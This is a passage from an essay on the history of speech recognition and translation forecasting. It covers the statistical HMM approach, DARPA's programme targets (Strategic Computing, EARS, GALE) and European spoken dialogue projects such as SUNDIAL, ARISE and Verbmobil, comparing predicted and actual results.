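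Each researcher's diagnosis matched their own specialty. Erman and colleagues say the systems followed the same pattern, with BBN emphasising language and phonetics, the Stanford group meaning and discourse, and Carnegie Mellon the organisation of the system, because those were the subjects each group knew best. Some research methods also hid weaknesses. The Stanford group compared search strategies using a simulated word recogniser, so its results could not show how much a real one would hurt performance.

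Work on phonetic knowledge continued into the 1980s. Huttenlocher and Zue (1983) of MIT showed that rough classes of sound, together with prosody, could rule out all but a few of the words in a large vocabulary. A recogniser could then avoid many of the fine distinctions it was likely to get wrong.

### The minority bet on counting

Four years before Lea, Arthur Samuel of Stanford had identified the same weak point but proposed a different solution. Samuel, known for a checkers program that improved with practice, asked ARPA for $226,266 over two years in *Proposal for Speech Understanding Research* (1973), about 1.5% of what the whole programme cost. He wanted to build a trainable "front end", the part of a recogniser that turns the signal into sounds, and supply it to the other contractors. They could then test their work on grammar and meaning without allowing for the faults of their own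 front ends.

An appendix to an earlier draft, Stanford University's *A Proposal for Speech Understanding Research* (1973), explains how the learning worked in checkers. The program kept a table with an entry for each combination of features of a position. During training it added one to a count A when the combination belonged to the preferred move, and one to a count D when it did not. The entry's value was

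C = (A − D) / (A + D),

so a combination that appeared 30 times in preferred moves and 10 times in others had a value of 0.5.

For speech, the tables held counts of sounds. One table might record whether the speaker's vocal cords were vibrating, with an entry for each combination of measurements. Every time a training recording produced a given combination, the program added one to its "yes" or "no" count. The entry's output was the share of yeses, so nobody had to write a rule. Samuel listed as an advantage that the computer could process the recordings one at a time without storing them all.

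The method still needed people to write out the sounds in every training recording, and it produced a sequence of sounds that other programs had to interpret. In an April 1973 draft of the Stanford University proposal, Samuel's group also hoped to eventually treat grammar and meaning in a similar way. They left that sentence out of the June and July versions but still mentioned mixing linguistic information into the tables.

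Baker's Dragon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM took the statistical approach beyond the front end. According to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, the underlying model originated in government-sponsored cryptography research in the 1960s. IBM also wanted to recognise words, whereas ARPA wanted correct responses. Erman and colleagues note that IBM's stated goals left little room for the strong constraints of grammar, meaning and task that ARPA's contractors used.

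KubeDojo lists a 1983 paper by Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer as the statement of IBM's approach and dates Robert Mercer's slogan "There is no data like more data" to 1985. Many researchers remained unconvinced by IBM's approach. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), from Bell Labs, still describes transcription as arguably impossible without some understanding of the message.

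### How the statistical method avoided the old problems

IBM's formulation treats recognition as a choice between possible word sequences. If X is the recorded sound and W a sequence of words, the recogniser looks for the W that is most probable given X. By Bayes' theorem,

P(W | X) = P(X | W) × P(W) / P(X).

P(X), the probability of the sound, is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it. It only needs to estimate how probable the sound is if the speaker said those words, and how probable the words are in the first place.

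A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes speech as a chain of states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a vowel. Each state has a probability of leading to each possible next state and a probability of producing each kind of sound. The states are called hidden because only the sound can be observed. Chains of states form words, and chains of words form sentences, so the whole recogniser is one large model.

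To train the model, engineers need recordings and transcripts of them. The training program starts with rough probabilities and uses them to calculate how likely it is that each state produced each short slice of sound. It then recalculates the probabilities from those results and repeats the process. Because the program includes every possible boundary in its calculations, nobody has to mark where one sound ends and the next begins.

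An n-gram model supplies the second quantity by counting text. A model that uses the previous two words would estimate, for example,

P(rings | till Bob) = count of "till Bob rings" / count of "till Bob".

Erman and colleagues use this phrase to show that a listener may be unsure whether the speaker said "till" or "tell", and "rings" or "brings". The following example uses invented numbers to show how a statistical recogniser would choose.

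| Candidate | Probability of the sound given the words | Probability of the words, per million | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| till Bob rings | 0.18 | 8 | 1.44 |
| tell Bob rings | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| till Bob brings | 0.22 | 4 | 0.88 |
| tell Bob brings | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

"Tell Bob brings" matches the sound better, but "till Bob rings" has a much higher product. The recogniser compares whole phrases before it decides on any vowel or consonant.

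The statistical approach avoided each of the problems that researchers had named. Lea wanted better segmentation and labelling, but Huang and colleagues write that doing these explicitly became unnecessary. The study group wanted syntax, semantics and knowledge of the task. Word counts capture some of all three, because people tend to say things that are grammatical, sensible and relevant. Hearsay-II's builders had to invent ways of combining the scores from different knowledge sources, whereas probabilities from sound and text can be multiplied. BBN's system already used Bayes' theorem to combine its scores, so the mathematics was familiar inside the ARPA programme.

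Linguists objected, correctly, that no natural language fits a model in which the next word depends on only a few earlier ones. Many AI researchers also doubted that so simple a model could substitute for higher-level knowledge. Huang and colleagues answer that the model is an approximation, not a theory of what language is, and that its states can be defined to include anything from the past that matters. This defence is sound, but it leaves open how much accuracy the approximation loses. Only experiments could settle that, and the dictation programs of the 1990s showed that the loss was tolerable for many uses.

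The theory of 1971 was right that the signal is ambiguous and that recognisers need context. Even Sphinx, an HMM system, needed a restrictive grammar to do well on its 997-word task. But the theory was wrong that the context had to come from programs that explicitly analysed grammar and meaning.

Lea was also partly right, because machines' handling of speech sounds was still a weak point twenty years after the review. Lippmann (1997), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, pointed out that people can recognise clearly spoken nonsense sentences, where grammar and meaning offer little help, and concluded that machines needed better modelling of the sounds themselves. HMMs had let engineers make progress without first solving the problem of labelling sounds.

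### Could they have known?

Experts in the 1970s had good reasons not to rely on large amounts of data. The Dragon speech recognizer needed 14 to 50 million instructions for each second of speech, which took Carnegie Mellon's computer at least 40 seconds. At that speed, a single pass through a thousand hours of recordings, a modest amount by later standards, would have taken four and a half years.

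Memory was just as limited. A 1,000-word vocabulary has a million possible word pairs and a billion possible triples. The computers Samuel offered for his project had about 261,000 words of main memory between them, and the whole Stanford laboratory shared them. There was also little electronic text in which to count word sequences. Huang and colleagues estimate that the available data has grown by several orders of magnitude since 1976, to thousands of hours of speech and trillions of words.

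The results available in 1977 did not clearly favour statistics. Dragon had beaten Hearsay-I, which suggested that one network was better than separate modules, but Harpy had then done better still without Dragon's probabilities. Reddy wrote in 1977 that the systems after Dragon did not use the Markov model, although Huang, Baker and Reddy, looking back in 2014, group Harpy with the Markov systems. A reader at the time could reasonably have concluded that the network and the search mattered and that the probabilities did not.

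ARPA's target probably encouraged that conclusion, because it made the statistical approach look less useful than it was. The contractors' task used an artificial grammar, so the network already excluded most wrong words and probabilities added little. Probabilities become valuable when almost any word can follow any other, which was closer to the problem IBM had chosen.

Researchers could still have used the computers they had to test whether more data helped. They could have trained Samuel's tables, or Dragon, on 10 sentences, then 20, 40 and 80, and plotted the errors on new speech. If errors were still falling steadily at 80, a shortage of data was at least one of the things holding recognition back. The test would not have shown how far more data could reduce errors, and a forecaster would still have had to guess when computers would be fast enough to use that data. Erman and colleagues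 saw that memory and processing were getting cheaper, but they took this to mean that Harpy-style networks could grow larger.

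## How well did American targets after 1976 predict progress?

In October 1983 ARPA, now called DARPA, returned to speech with new goals and target dates. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed a machine intelligence programme, including speech, that would cost about $600 million in its first five years. The planners blamed the limits of earlier speech systems on slow computers and on a poor understanding of speech sounds, which Lea had also blamed in 1977.

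### Goals without an error rate

DARPA wanted speech recognition for two military jobs. A fighter pilot would give short commands through a face mask, in noise of up to 115 decibels. A naval commander would question a battle-management computer in ordinary sentences, with a vocabulary of thousands of words, in a much quieter place.

| Fiscal year | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 100 words, one known speaker, severe noise, moderate stress | Unclear |
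| 1988 | 1,000 words, moderate limits on grammar, adjusting to each speaker, low noise | Met |
| 1989 | 200 words, any speaker, strict grammar, severe noise, high stress | Probably missed |
| 1992 | 10,000 words, any speaker, natural grammar, moderate noise | Vocabulary reached, noise condition missed |

Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx met the 1988 goal on its 997-word task when using the grammar that left about 60 possible next words. It did so without adjusting to each speaker, though DARPA had been willing to allow that.

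The cockpit goals went worse. According to Inknowvation's contract listing *SBIR-STTR Award*, the government gave Dragon Systems, co-founded by James Baker, $251,991 in April 1993 to develop a small-vocabulary recogniser that would work for any speaker, as part of work on noisy settings such as military aircraft. DARPA had wanted something close to this by 1989. The contract suggests that the goal was still unmet, but it's not conclusive, since agencies also pay to improve things that already work.

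Whether the targets for 1992 were met depends on the test conditions. In the early 1990s, DARPA's contractors tested their systems on sentences read aloud from newspapers, with vocabularies of 5,000 and then 20,000 words. But Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, still found that even minor noise could severely degrade recognition.

None of the four goals included an error rate, although the 1971 target had one and the 1983 plan's goal for processing written text required at least 95% accuracy. A system that accepted 10,000 words and got most of them wrong would have met the 1992 goal as written.

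DARPA estimated that the 10,000-word system would need about 20 billion instructions per second. By the late 1990s, dictation programs with larger vocabularies ran on personal computers that managed a few hundred million. The comparison isn't exact, because those programs were used in quiet rooms and could adjust to one user. Still, Harpy had also needed far less computing than its planners allowed. In both cases the planners seem to have overestimated the computing that a large vocabulary required, and in 1983 they underestimated the difficulty of noise.

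### Shared tests

In the later 1980s DARPA changed how it judged its contractors, addressing Lea's 1977 complaint that nobody could compare systems built for different tasks. Every laboratory received the same recordings and transcripts for training. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then sent them the same new recordings without transcripts. Each laboratory ran its recogniser on these and returned the output, which NIST scored with one program. Researchers then met to explain what they had done. Laboratories without a DARPA contract could also take part.

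Forecasters could now start from a measured error rate and rate of improvement. If errors on a task fall by a quarter each year, simple arithmetic gives the year in which they will reach any given level.

The arithmetic works only within one task, though, and DARPA kept changing the task. *Babel Overview* (2011), from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, charts benchmark results from 1988 to 2011. It has separate curves for read speech, spoken air travel queries, broadcast news and telephone conversations, and a band showing human transcribers' error rates at 2 to 4%. When DARPA moved to harder material, error rates started high again. Around 2002, according to Speech Technology, error rates on telephone conversations were still 25 to 30%, about ten times higher than on simpler problems.

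Even within one task, the recordings differed from year to year, so a lower error rate could result from an easier test. DARPA's next large programme therefore added a fixed test set. Contractors could run their systems on it every year but never saw the correct transcripts.

### EARS: five times fewer errors in five years

The EARS programme (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text) began in 2002. Phil Woodland of Cambridge University, whose group was one of the contractors, set out the programme's English targets in a talk to the other teams. The figures below come from that talk, *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004). "Real time" means that the system takes no longer to transcribe a recording than the recording lasts.

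| Evaluation | Broadcast news, word error rate | Telephone conversations, word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (starting point) | 18.0%, no time limit | 27.8%, no time limit |
| 2003 | 14.4%, 20 times real time | 22.2%, no time limit |
| 2004 | 9.6%, 10 times real time | 15.6%, 20 times real time |
| 2005 | 6.0%, real time | 10.0%, 10 times real time |
| 2007 | None | 5.6%, real time |

The targets required errors to fall by about 27% a year while the computing allowance shrank. DARPA also made continued funding depend on meeting them.

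In 2003 the best systems easily beat the first targets, with error rates of 12.3% on broadcasts and 17.4% on telephone calls. The telephone error rate had fallen by 37% in a year. A forecaster who extrapolated that decline would have expected the rate to reach 5.6% in late 2005, two years ahead of DARPA's schedule.

Results looked much less encouraging when systems had to keep up with the speaker. The best real-time error rate on telephone speech in 2003 was 25.9%, so teams had to remove 78% of the errors in four years to reach 5.6% by 2007.

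DARPA never tested whether the final target had been met. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* reports results from the 2003 and 2004 evaluations, and in 2005 DARPA was launching a successor programme. Progress on conversational speech then slowed for the rest of the decade. In 2017, ten years after the EARS deadline, IBM announced an error rate of 5.5% on another set of telephone conversations, according to Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy*.

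Contractors also tried to change how DARPA measured success. Woodland explained that human transcribers often disagree about unclear passages, so even a perfect machine would appear to make some errors. The teams proposed scoring only the words on which two independent transcribers agreed. He expected this to lower every error rate by a roughly constant amount. The proposal was reasonable, but it would have mattered more as the targets got tighter. A reduction of two points (an invented figure) would hardly matter at 18%, but it would turn a failing 7.6% into a passing 5.6%.

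### GALE: 95% accuracy in five years

The successor was GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), which aimed to turn Arabic and Chinese speech and text into English. A Military.com article, *DARPA* (2005), reported that the agency wanted 95% accuracy from both speech and text. In a talk, *Language Research at DARPA* (2006), the programme manager, Joseph Olive, said translations were then 55% accurate from text and 35% from speech. He expected 75% and 65% the next year and 95% within five years.

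This target was far more ambitious than that of EARS. To go from 35% to 95% accuracy, the teams had to cut errors from 65% to 5%, or by about 40% a year for five years.

DARPA measured accuracy by having people correct the machine's English. Editors compared it with a careful human translation and made as few changes as they could until the meaning matched. The error rate was

(substitutions + deletions + insertions + moved words or phrases) / words in the human translation.

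Olive gave an example in which a machine translated the name of the Iraqi city of Baquba as "penalty" and lost the name of al-Qaeda. Editors needed 11 changes for 33 words, so the translation's accuracy was 67%.

The score depended heavily on the editors. Roukos (2006), in *Rosetta*, a talk about IBM's part in GALE, compared two groups of editors who had corrected translations of the same 18 Arabic news articles. The official editors found error rates of 19 to 21% for the three teams, and IBM's own editors found 33 to 34%. The first-year target for text was 25% errors, so all three teams would have passed with the official editors and failed with IBM's.

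IBM's speech results were also close to the limit. The first-year target allowed 35% errors in translations of speech. IBM's system had error rates of 29.2% on Arabic news broadcasts and 35.6% on Arabic talk shows, and 32.4% and 37.1% on the Chinese equivalents. These average about 32% for Arabic and 35% for Chinese. Roukos announced that IBM had hit the target, but it would have missed if DARPA had applied the target to talk shows alone.

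The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation* reported that the teams had largely met the first-year targets. DARPA had been prepared to drop a team, but kept all three because each had made significant progress. According to the Southeast Missourian's *High-tech federal agency trying to build a better translator*, DARPA then required systems to reach high accuracy on a very high percentage of documents, so good translations could no longer make up for bad ones.

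By the third phase, the best team was starting to miss targets. *AGILE* (Makhoul 2010), BBN's report to DARPA, records that the team BBN led met all four Arabic targets, for newswire, web text, news broadcasts and talk shows. In Chinese it met only the target for web text, though it came close on the others. Makhoul added that human translators had also done worse on Chinese than on Arabic. DARPA had still set the same 95% goal for both languages.

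The goal seems to have softened. A mid-programme article by AFCEA, a military communications association, put current translation accuracy at about 75% and the goal at 85 to 95%.

### IBM's superhuman recogniser

IBM had an even broader goal, which Howard-Spink's *IBM's Superhuman Speech* (2002) described as an "eight-year mission" to build a recogniser that outperformed people. David Nahamoo, who managed the research, estimated that machines made three to ten times as many errors as humans, depending on the task.

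IBM's researchers confirmed the aim in *Toward Domain-Independent Conversational Speech Recognition* (Kingsbury, Mangu and colleagues, 2003). They wanted to match or exceed human performance across all uses, speakers and acoustic conditions, a goal they called "admittedly aggressive". They aimed to cut errors by 25% each year and expected the project to last for the rest of the decade. In 2002 IBM's system got 32.0% of the words wrong on their test, which combined telephone conversations, a meeting, two call centres and voicemail.

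Eight yearly reductions of 25% would bring 32.0% down to 3.2%, within IARPA's human range of 2 to 4%. They would also close a tenfold gap, the largest in Nahamoo's estimate. So the forecast was reasonable if IBM could keep up that rate.

IBM's error rate on telephone conversations fell from 29.0% in 2002 to 5.5% in 2017, an average relative decline of roughly 10% a year, although the two tests used different recordings. IBM put human error on the 2017 test at 5.1%. The 2017 result was for telephone conversations only.

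IBM had not postponed its deadline by November 2007, when the project had about three years left. *IBM strives for super-human speech recognition* (2007) reported that Nahamoo still hoped for substantial improvements by the end of the decade. One of his goals was for a single computer to beat a human at real-time dictation of lectures, telephone calls and broadcasts in 50 languages.

### What the Academy's experts expected by 2000

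Forecasters with no programme to run were more cautious. In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences published a volume on voice communication with machines, which included a session on what the technology would be like in 2001. The session's three speakers attached no dates to their predictions. Elsewhere in the volume, James Flanagan, who had spent much of his career at Bell Labs, listed advances that seemed likely by 2000, and several are specific enough to check (Flanagan 1994, *Speech Communication*).

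He expected reliable systems to be in broad use, conversing with people on particular tasks with vocabularies of 100,000 words. This was partly right. By 2002 people could book flights by telephone, but according to Howard-Spink such systems relied on limited, specialised vocabularies. He also expected recognition of any speaker on any subject to remain far off, and he was right.

Flanagan also thought machines could equal people at recognising limited vocabularies in noise, though he called this one of his more problematic estimates. Price's 1998 assessment suggests the forecast failed, and in 2002 IBM still listed errors caused by noise among the main problems it had to solve.

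His forecast about computers was the most accurate. He expected a single chip to perform about a billion arithmetic operations per second by 2000, and chips did. He added that if researchers made good use of that power, 2001 might see a conversational machine like HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. No such machine existed in 2001.

Flanagan is also one of the few forecasters in this field who checked his old predictions in print. He found slides from 1980 with forecasts for five and ten years ahead, and judged about half of them accurate. He had missed an important speech compression method, although he had been in close contact with the research behind it. He was scoring himself and didn't list all the forecasts, but his claim was more modest than the one Reddy made about his own predictions.

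### Is a target a forecast?

The American targets did much better over one year than over longer periods.

| Target | Years ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EARS, first year | 1 | Met easily |
| GALE, first year | 1 | Largely met |
| Strategic Computing, 100 words in noise | 3 | Unclear |
| GALE, third phase | About 3 | BBN's team met five of eight |
| Strategic Computing, 1,000 words | 5 | Met |
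| EARS, final year | 5 | Dropped before the deadline |
| GALE, 95% accuracy | 5 | About 75% in mid-programme |
| Strategic Computing, 200 words in noise | 6 | Probably missed |
| IBM, superhuman recognition | 8 | Missed by at least seven years |
| Strategic Computing, 10,000 words | 9 | Partly met |

One explanation is that DARPA set near and distant targets differently. It could set first-year targets slightly beyond what existing systems had just scored. For EARS, it asked for a 20% cut in the first year, less than the yearly average the programme needed. It based the distant targets on what the military wanted. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA set many of the 1983 benchmarks with its planned applications specifically in mind. The accuracy an analyst needs in a translation does not help predict when a machine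 will achieve it.

DARPA also didn't intend its targets to be the most likely outcome. In 1983 it wanted applications that would demand an "aggressive but feasible" level of capability. If it chose goals with a one in three chance of success, missing two thirds of them would be a sign of good calibration. But DARPA published no probabilities, so nobody can check whether its targets were well calibrated.

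DARPA's funding complicates the comparison further. During EARS, DARPA paid for about 2,000 hours of new telephone recordings, which helped give the teams roughly ten times as much training data as before. A forecaster who predicted the 2004 results without knowing about that purchase would have missed one of the main causes. DARPA could also end a programme before its last deadline, as it did with EARS, so counting only the targets it tested will make the record look better than it was.

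Targets still contain some information about the future. DARPA and its contractors had money and reputations at stake, so both sides probably thought at least one team could meet each first-year target. For later years, the contractors' comments are a better guide. In February 2004, just after reporting that the teams had met every first-year goal, Woodland told them that the targets after that year's evaluation were "extremely challenging".

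## What did European spoken dialogue projects promise, and what did they deliver?

While DARPA's contractors competed to lower error rates, the European Commission and the German government funded work on systems that could take part in a conversation. Most European projects of the late 1980s and 1990s aimed to answer telephone enquiries about trains and flights in several languages. One aimed to translate between people in the same room. Both tasks required more than speech recognition.

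### SUNDIAL

SUNDIAL (Speech Understanding and Dialogue) began in September 1988 under ESPRIT, the European Communities' research programme in information technology. The British company Logica led it, with partners in France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. *Speech Understanding and Dialogue over the telephone* (Peckham, 1991) set out the plan. Callers would talk by telephone about specific topics such as flight arrivals, in English, French, German or Italian. The systems would accept any speaker and a vocabulary of 1,000 to 2,000 words. The partners would demonstrate complete systems in July 1991 and finish in July 1993, after 170 person-years of work.

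They kept to this schedule. *The SUNDIAL Speech Understanding and Dialogue Project* (Fraser, 1993) reported that the project ended in August 1993 with working systems and vocabularies of around 1,000 words, the bottom of the planned range. But the official objective on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, promised "extensive user trials" without a target for the share of calls that should succeed. DARPA's 1983 speech goals also lacked a target success rate.

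SUNDIAL's planners disagreed with the priorities of DARPA's programme on spoken air travel queries, which put most of its effort into better recognition. Fraser argued that each component only had to be good enough for the whole system to be usable, because people also mishear each other and recover by asking again.

To find out what callers would say, the researchers first recorded calls to British Airways' flight information line. They then ran "Wizard of Oz" simulations, in which volunteers thought they were talking to a computer but were actually talking to a person whose voice was processed to sound synthetic. The volunteers used fewer words, a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar than British Airways' callers, and almost never talked over the other party. So a forecaster relying on recordings of human conversations would have overestimated the difficulty of the task.

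Fraser's main measure was transaction success. A call counted as a success if the system gave a correct answer, gave one after relaxing one of the caller's conditions, or correctly found that no answer existed. When the system had difficulty, it passed the caller to a human agent.

*A new generation of spoken dialogue systems* (Peckham, 1993) reported the best-known result, a 96% success rate for the English flight system over a local office exchange, "using untrained speakers". According to Fraser, these speakers were staff of Vocalis, Logica's successor in the project, and most had used a speech recogniser before, though none had helped to design SUNDIAL. When inexperienced callers in Guildford rang the system in Cambridge over the public network, 70% of transactions succeeded. Fraser suspected that both the callers' inexperience and the distortion on the line lowered the success rate,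 but the trial can't separate their effects because both changed at once. He also warned that the samples were small.

One of Fraser's transcripts records a successful call in which the caller asked when that day's Madrid flight would arrive. The system asked for the flight number, which the caller didn't know, and then where the flight left from. The caller said "Madrid", and the system asked whether that was Paris. The caller repeated it, and the system suggested Copenhagen. It recognized Madrid on the third attempt, then asked for the destination and the departure time and confirmed each one. The caller needed ten turns to get the arrival time.

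### Train timetables by telephone

Railways had a use for such systems. According to CORDIS, European railway enquiry centres took more than 200 million calls a year, and at least 20% of calls went unanswered. *A spoken dialog system for the Dutch public transport information service* (Strik, Russel and colleagues, 1997) reports more than 12 million calls in 1996, of which operators handled about 9 million.

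RailTel, an EU-funded preparatory study with a field trial, looked ahead to services that could handle "millions of calls each year in each country", according to CORDIS, but gave no date. For the trial, 100 speakers each of English, French and German phoned an automated service and filled in a short questionnaire. Many answers were positive, and Billi and Lamel (1997) concluded in *RailTel* that a simple dialogue was feasible if the system led it and the design was good. But the callers had agreed to take part in a trial, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how passengers in a hurry would respond.

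CSELT, the Italian telecommunications laboratory, ran a much harder test in the mid-1990s. In *Dialogos*, Albesano, Baggia and colleagues describe recruiting 493 people from all over Italy, matched to the regional spread of telephone customers. Each made three calls over the public network, some from phone boxes, cars and stations. The system had a vocabulary of 3,471 words, 2,983 of them station names. It recognised only 61% of words correctly but completed 71.7% of the dialogues, because it could ask again and use the expected type of answer to interpret what callers said.

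The researchers raised the 71.7% to 84.4% by leaving out calls that failed because the user did not cooperate. The lower figure is more useful for predicting how a public service would perform, since a railway must also serve uncooperative callers. Callers learned with practice, and user failures fell from 19.1% of first calls to 12.0% of third calls. But in the third call people could choose their own cities, and system failures rose from 10.3% to 16.8%, partly because some of those cities were not in the database.

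ARISE (Automatic Railway Information Systems for Europe), which ran from October 1996 to December 1998, then tried to turn prototypes into services. According to CORDIS, the partners believed at the outset that the technology already existed and that the main challenge was quality, especially where customers expected good service. They planned to test the systems with 50 to 100 closely monitored participants, then experts, then more than 500 friendly callers, and finally several thousand members of the public. They expected to offer the systems to the public at the end of the project.

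They had also planned to install systems for Dutch, English, French and Italian customers. *Overview of the ARISE project* (den Os, Boves and colleagues, 1999) lists four prototypes in three languages, with two in French and none in English. The results summary in CORDIS's *Automatic Railway Information Systems for Europe* still lists four languages.

The clearest improvement came in France, where the national railway, SNCF, repeatedly tested one of the French systems between November 1997 and November 1998 with callers recruited by an independent company. *Gestionnaire de dialogue pour un système d'informations à reconnaissance vocale* (Rosset and Lamel, 2001) reports that the share of calls in which every request succeeded rose from 16% for the first version to 85.2% for the last.

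Better recognition doesn't explain all of the improvement. When the recogniser got 30% of words wrong, 63% of dialogues succeeded with the 1997 version and 73% with the 1998 version. The later version was better at noticing contradictions and at following callers who changed the subject. Even so, callers had not requested 21% of its changes of subject in November 1998, down from 40% in May.

The success rates of the European telephone systems are hard to compare, because the callers differed so much.

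| System | Callers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SUNDIAL, Italian | Project team, office exchange | Over 95% |
| SUNDIAL, Italian | First-time users, office exchange | Over 75% |
| SUNDIAL, English | Staff of a speech company, office exchange | 96% |
| SUNDIAL, English | First-time users, public network | 70% |
| Dialogos, Italian | 493 recruited people, public network | 71.7% |
| ARISE, French, last version | Recruited by an independent company | 85.2% |

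First-time users completed roughly 70 to 85% of their calls, and the completion rates above 95% all come from people who worked in the field. A forecaster who took the best published rate in 1993 as the starting point for a public service would have been several years too optimistic.

### Which services reached the public

Fraser concluded from the Italian trials that telephone dialogues of this kind were "technically realisable within the short to medium term". That forecast came true quickly. A German train timetable service built by the Dutch electronics company Philips began running in February 1994, six months after SUNDIAL ended, and CORDIS gives its success rate as 80%. *The Philips Automatic Train Timetable Information-System* (Aust et al., 1995) describes a system that covered 1,200 German cities and let people speak freely without instructions. The service was not a SUNDIAL product.

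VIOS, the Dutch railway service, opened to callers during ARISE (Sturm, den Os and Boves, 1999, *Issues in spoken dialogue systems*). ARISE used VIOS as the starting point for its own Dutch prototype. In France, SNCF was still testing with recruited callers a month before the project ended, so a public launch by December 1998 looks unlikely.

Italy eventually had the largest service of the three. Speech Technology's *Loquendo Automates Railway Information Service* describes the FS Informa line, which took 30,000 calls a day and handled 90% of them without a human agent. The figures appear to come from Loquendo, which supplied the system, and a call that ends without an agent may still leave the caller without an answer. But 30,000 calls a day is about 11 million a year, the scale RailTel had envisaged for each country.

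### Verbmobil

Verbmobil, a German project, was more ambitious. Wahlster (1993), in *Verbmobil*, described its long-term vision as a portable device that people would take to meetings to translate their speech. His institute, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, coordinated the project. The research ministry committed 60 million Deutschmarks for the first four years, starting in May 1993, and an industrial consortium added more. Wahlster expected the whole project to take 8 to 10 years, with a demonstrator after two years and a research prototype after four.

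The first version would do much less than the vision suggests. A German speaker and a Japanese speaker who both understood some English would talk mostly in English and use the machine only when they got stuck. The demonstrator would handle only conversations in which two people with calendars agree on a date for their next meeting.

The project largely kept to its timetable. It showed its research prototype in October 1996, seven months early. Powell's, a bookseller, gives the consortium's dates as 1993 to 2000. Bub, Wahlster and Waibel report in *Verbmobil* that the prototype translated 74.2% of spontaneously spoken German turns into English approximately correctly. Professional interpreters counted a translation as correct if it was understandable and kept the original's information. The final evaluation covered about 20,000 turns.

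Three features of the test make the 74.2% look better than it was. First, the test set included only utterances made up entirely of the 2,461 words in the system's vocabulary, whereas people in real conversations also use other words.

Second, users would have heard good translations of 74.2% of turns only if Verbmobil always picked a good translation when it had one. It translated each turn in three ways. One method used full grammatical analysis, one filled in templates, and one looked up the most similar of about 20,000 stored entries. Each method alone got between 46.3% and 51.9% of turns right. At least two methods were right on 48.8% of turns, and only one was right on a further 12.3%, 8.1% and 5.0%, one share for each method. These four shares add up to 74.2%, so the figure includes every turn that any method got right and is an upper limit on what users would have heard.

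Third, the interpreters judged single turns, but people making an appointment need most of their turns to work. If a negotiation needed five translated turns and the errors were independent, all five would be right only about 22% of the time (0.742⁵). The real outlook was better, because the speakers could have repeated themselves or switched to English.

The prototype also missed parts of the plan. Wahlster had wanted translation in close to real time, but the 1996 system took 5.7 times as long as the speech, and it ran on workstations rather than anything portable. He had planned to extend the subject matter considerably for the research prototype, but the published result covers only appointment scheduling. Houlder (1996), in the *Financial Times* report *Challenge of translating the spoken word*, put the Japanese vocabulary at 400 words and called the prototype a step, "albeit an early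 one", towards translating complex conversation.

### The feasibility study

The ministry had commissioned two feasibility studies before it funded Verbmobil. German companies and universities that hoped to do the work wrote one. The linguists Martin Kay and Jean Mark Gawron and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote the other at Stanford University's Center for the Study of Language and Information. They finished it in August 1991 and published it as a book in 1994 (Kay, Gawron and Norvig, in *Verbmobil*).

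Wahlster wrote that both studies were positive, but the Stanford study was also quite cautious. The bookseller Blackwell's summarises its argument that a speech translation system has all the technical problems of understanding and generating language, plus the special difficulties of translation. The recommendations deal with overlapping speech, background noise and people who correct themselves in mid-sentence. For a first product, Kay and colleagues proposed a restricted domain with cooperative speakers and a purpose clear enough to evaluate the result against. Their candidates included trucking, conference registration and contract negotiations.

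Verbmobil followed much of this advice and chose an even narrower subject. It avoided overlapping speech by making the speaker hold down a button, but it still had to cope with false starts and self-corrections, as the study had warned.

The study's caution about restricted conditions proved right. Waibel (1997) reported that no commercial speech translation system was in operation, and that researchers had tested prototypes only with cooperative users, on very limited subjects and without significant noise. But the study's warnings were about difficulty, so their accuracy is little evidence that it could have predicted when a working product would arrive. Machines that translate conversation for the public came much later and relied largely on other methods.

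### Expected and actual bottlenecks

The planners expected conversation to be the hard part. Peckham wrote in 1991 that the dialogue component would probably be crucial to any robust speech-based information system. SUNDIAL's partners therefore designed one dialogue manager for all four languages. This program tracked the conversation and decided what to say next, and the partners assumed that its general rules, such as the rule that a question calls for an answer, would carry over from one task to another.

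The shared program was awkward to use, partly because teams in four countries were writing it, and each language ended up with its own variant. The Italian variant did better than the general one with both novices and experts because it was more tightly constrained. Tight constraints had also contributed much to Harpy's success in 1976.

Recognition mattered more than the planners had supposed. Fraser was right that components need only be good enough, but over real telephone lines they often weren't. *A spoken dialogue system for German intercity train timetable inquiries* (Eckert, Kuhn and colleagues, 1993) reports that the German SUNDIAL recogniser got more than 92% of words right on its own test set. Dialogos, a different system, for Italian, got 61% right when the public used it. Bub and colleagues credited much of Verbmobil's progress in translation to its recogniser, whose word accuracy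 rose from 45% in 1993 to 87% in 1996.

Everyday words were less of an obstacle than the plans implied, but names were more of one. Wahlster thought the language of Verbmobil's chosen subjects was ordinary enough that the project's linguistic knowledge could "simply be extended" to larger domains. The project expanded its German word list from 610 to 2,461 words. But most of the words a train timetable system needs are place names, and the caller in Fraser's transcript had to say "Madrid" three times.

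Covering several languages was less of a technical problem than it had seemed. SUNDIAL's four systems used the same internal notation for meaning, so researchers could combine the part that understood English with the part that answered in German, and sometimes did so by accident. The obstacle was collecting recordings and writing grammars for every language, which may be why Verbmobil's Japanese remained so small. *Best practice in spoken language dialogue systems engineering*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, describes building spoken dialogue systems as time-consuming and expensive, and urges developers to reuse components.

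The trials also exposed a problem that did not show up in any component's score. Sturm and colleagues concluded that all the difficulties they observed in the Dutch system arose because neither the caller nor the machine could infer what the other wanted or could do. They shortened dialogues by having the system explicitly confirm an item only when the recogniser was unsure of it. In *Dialogue management in the dutch ARISE train timetable information system* (1999), they tested this with 25 experts and more than 200 anonymous calls, and found only slightly higher success rates.

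### Forecasts with dates

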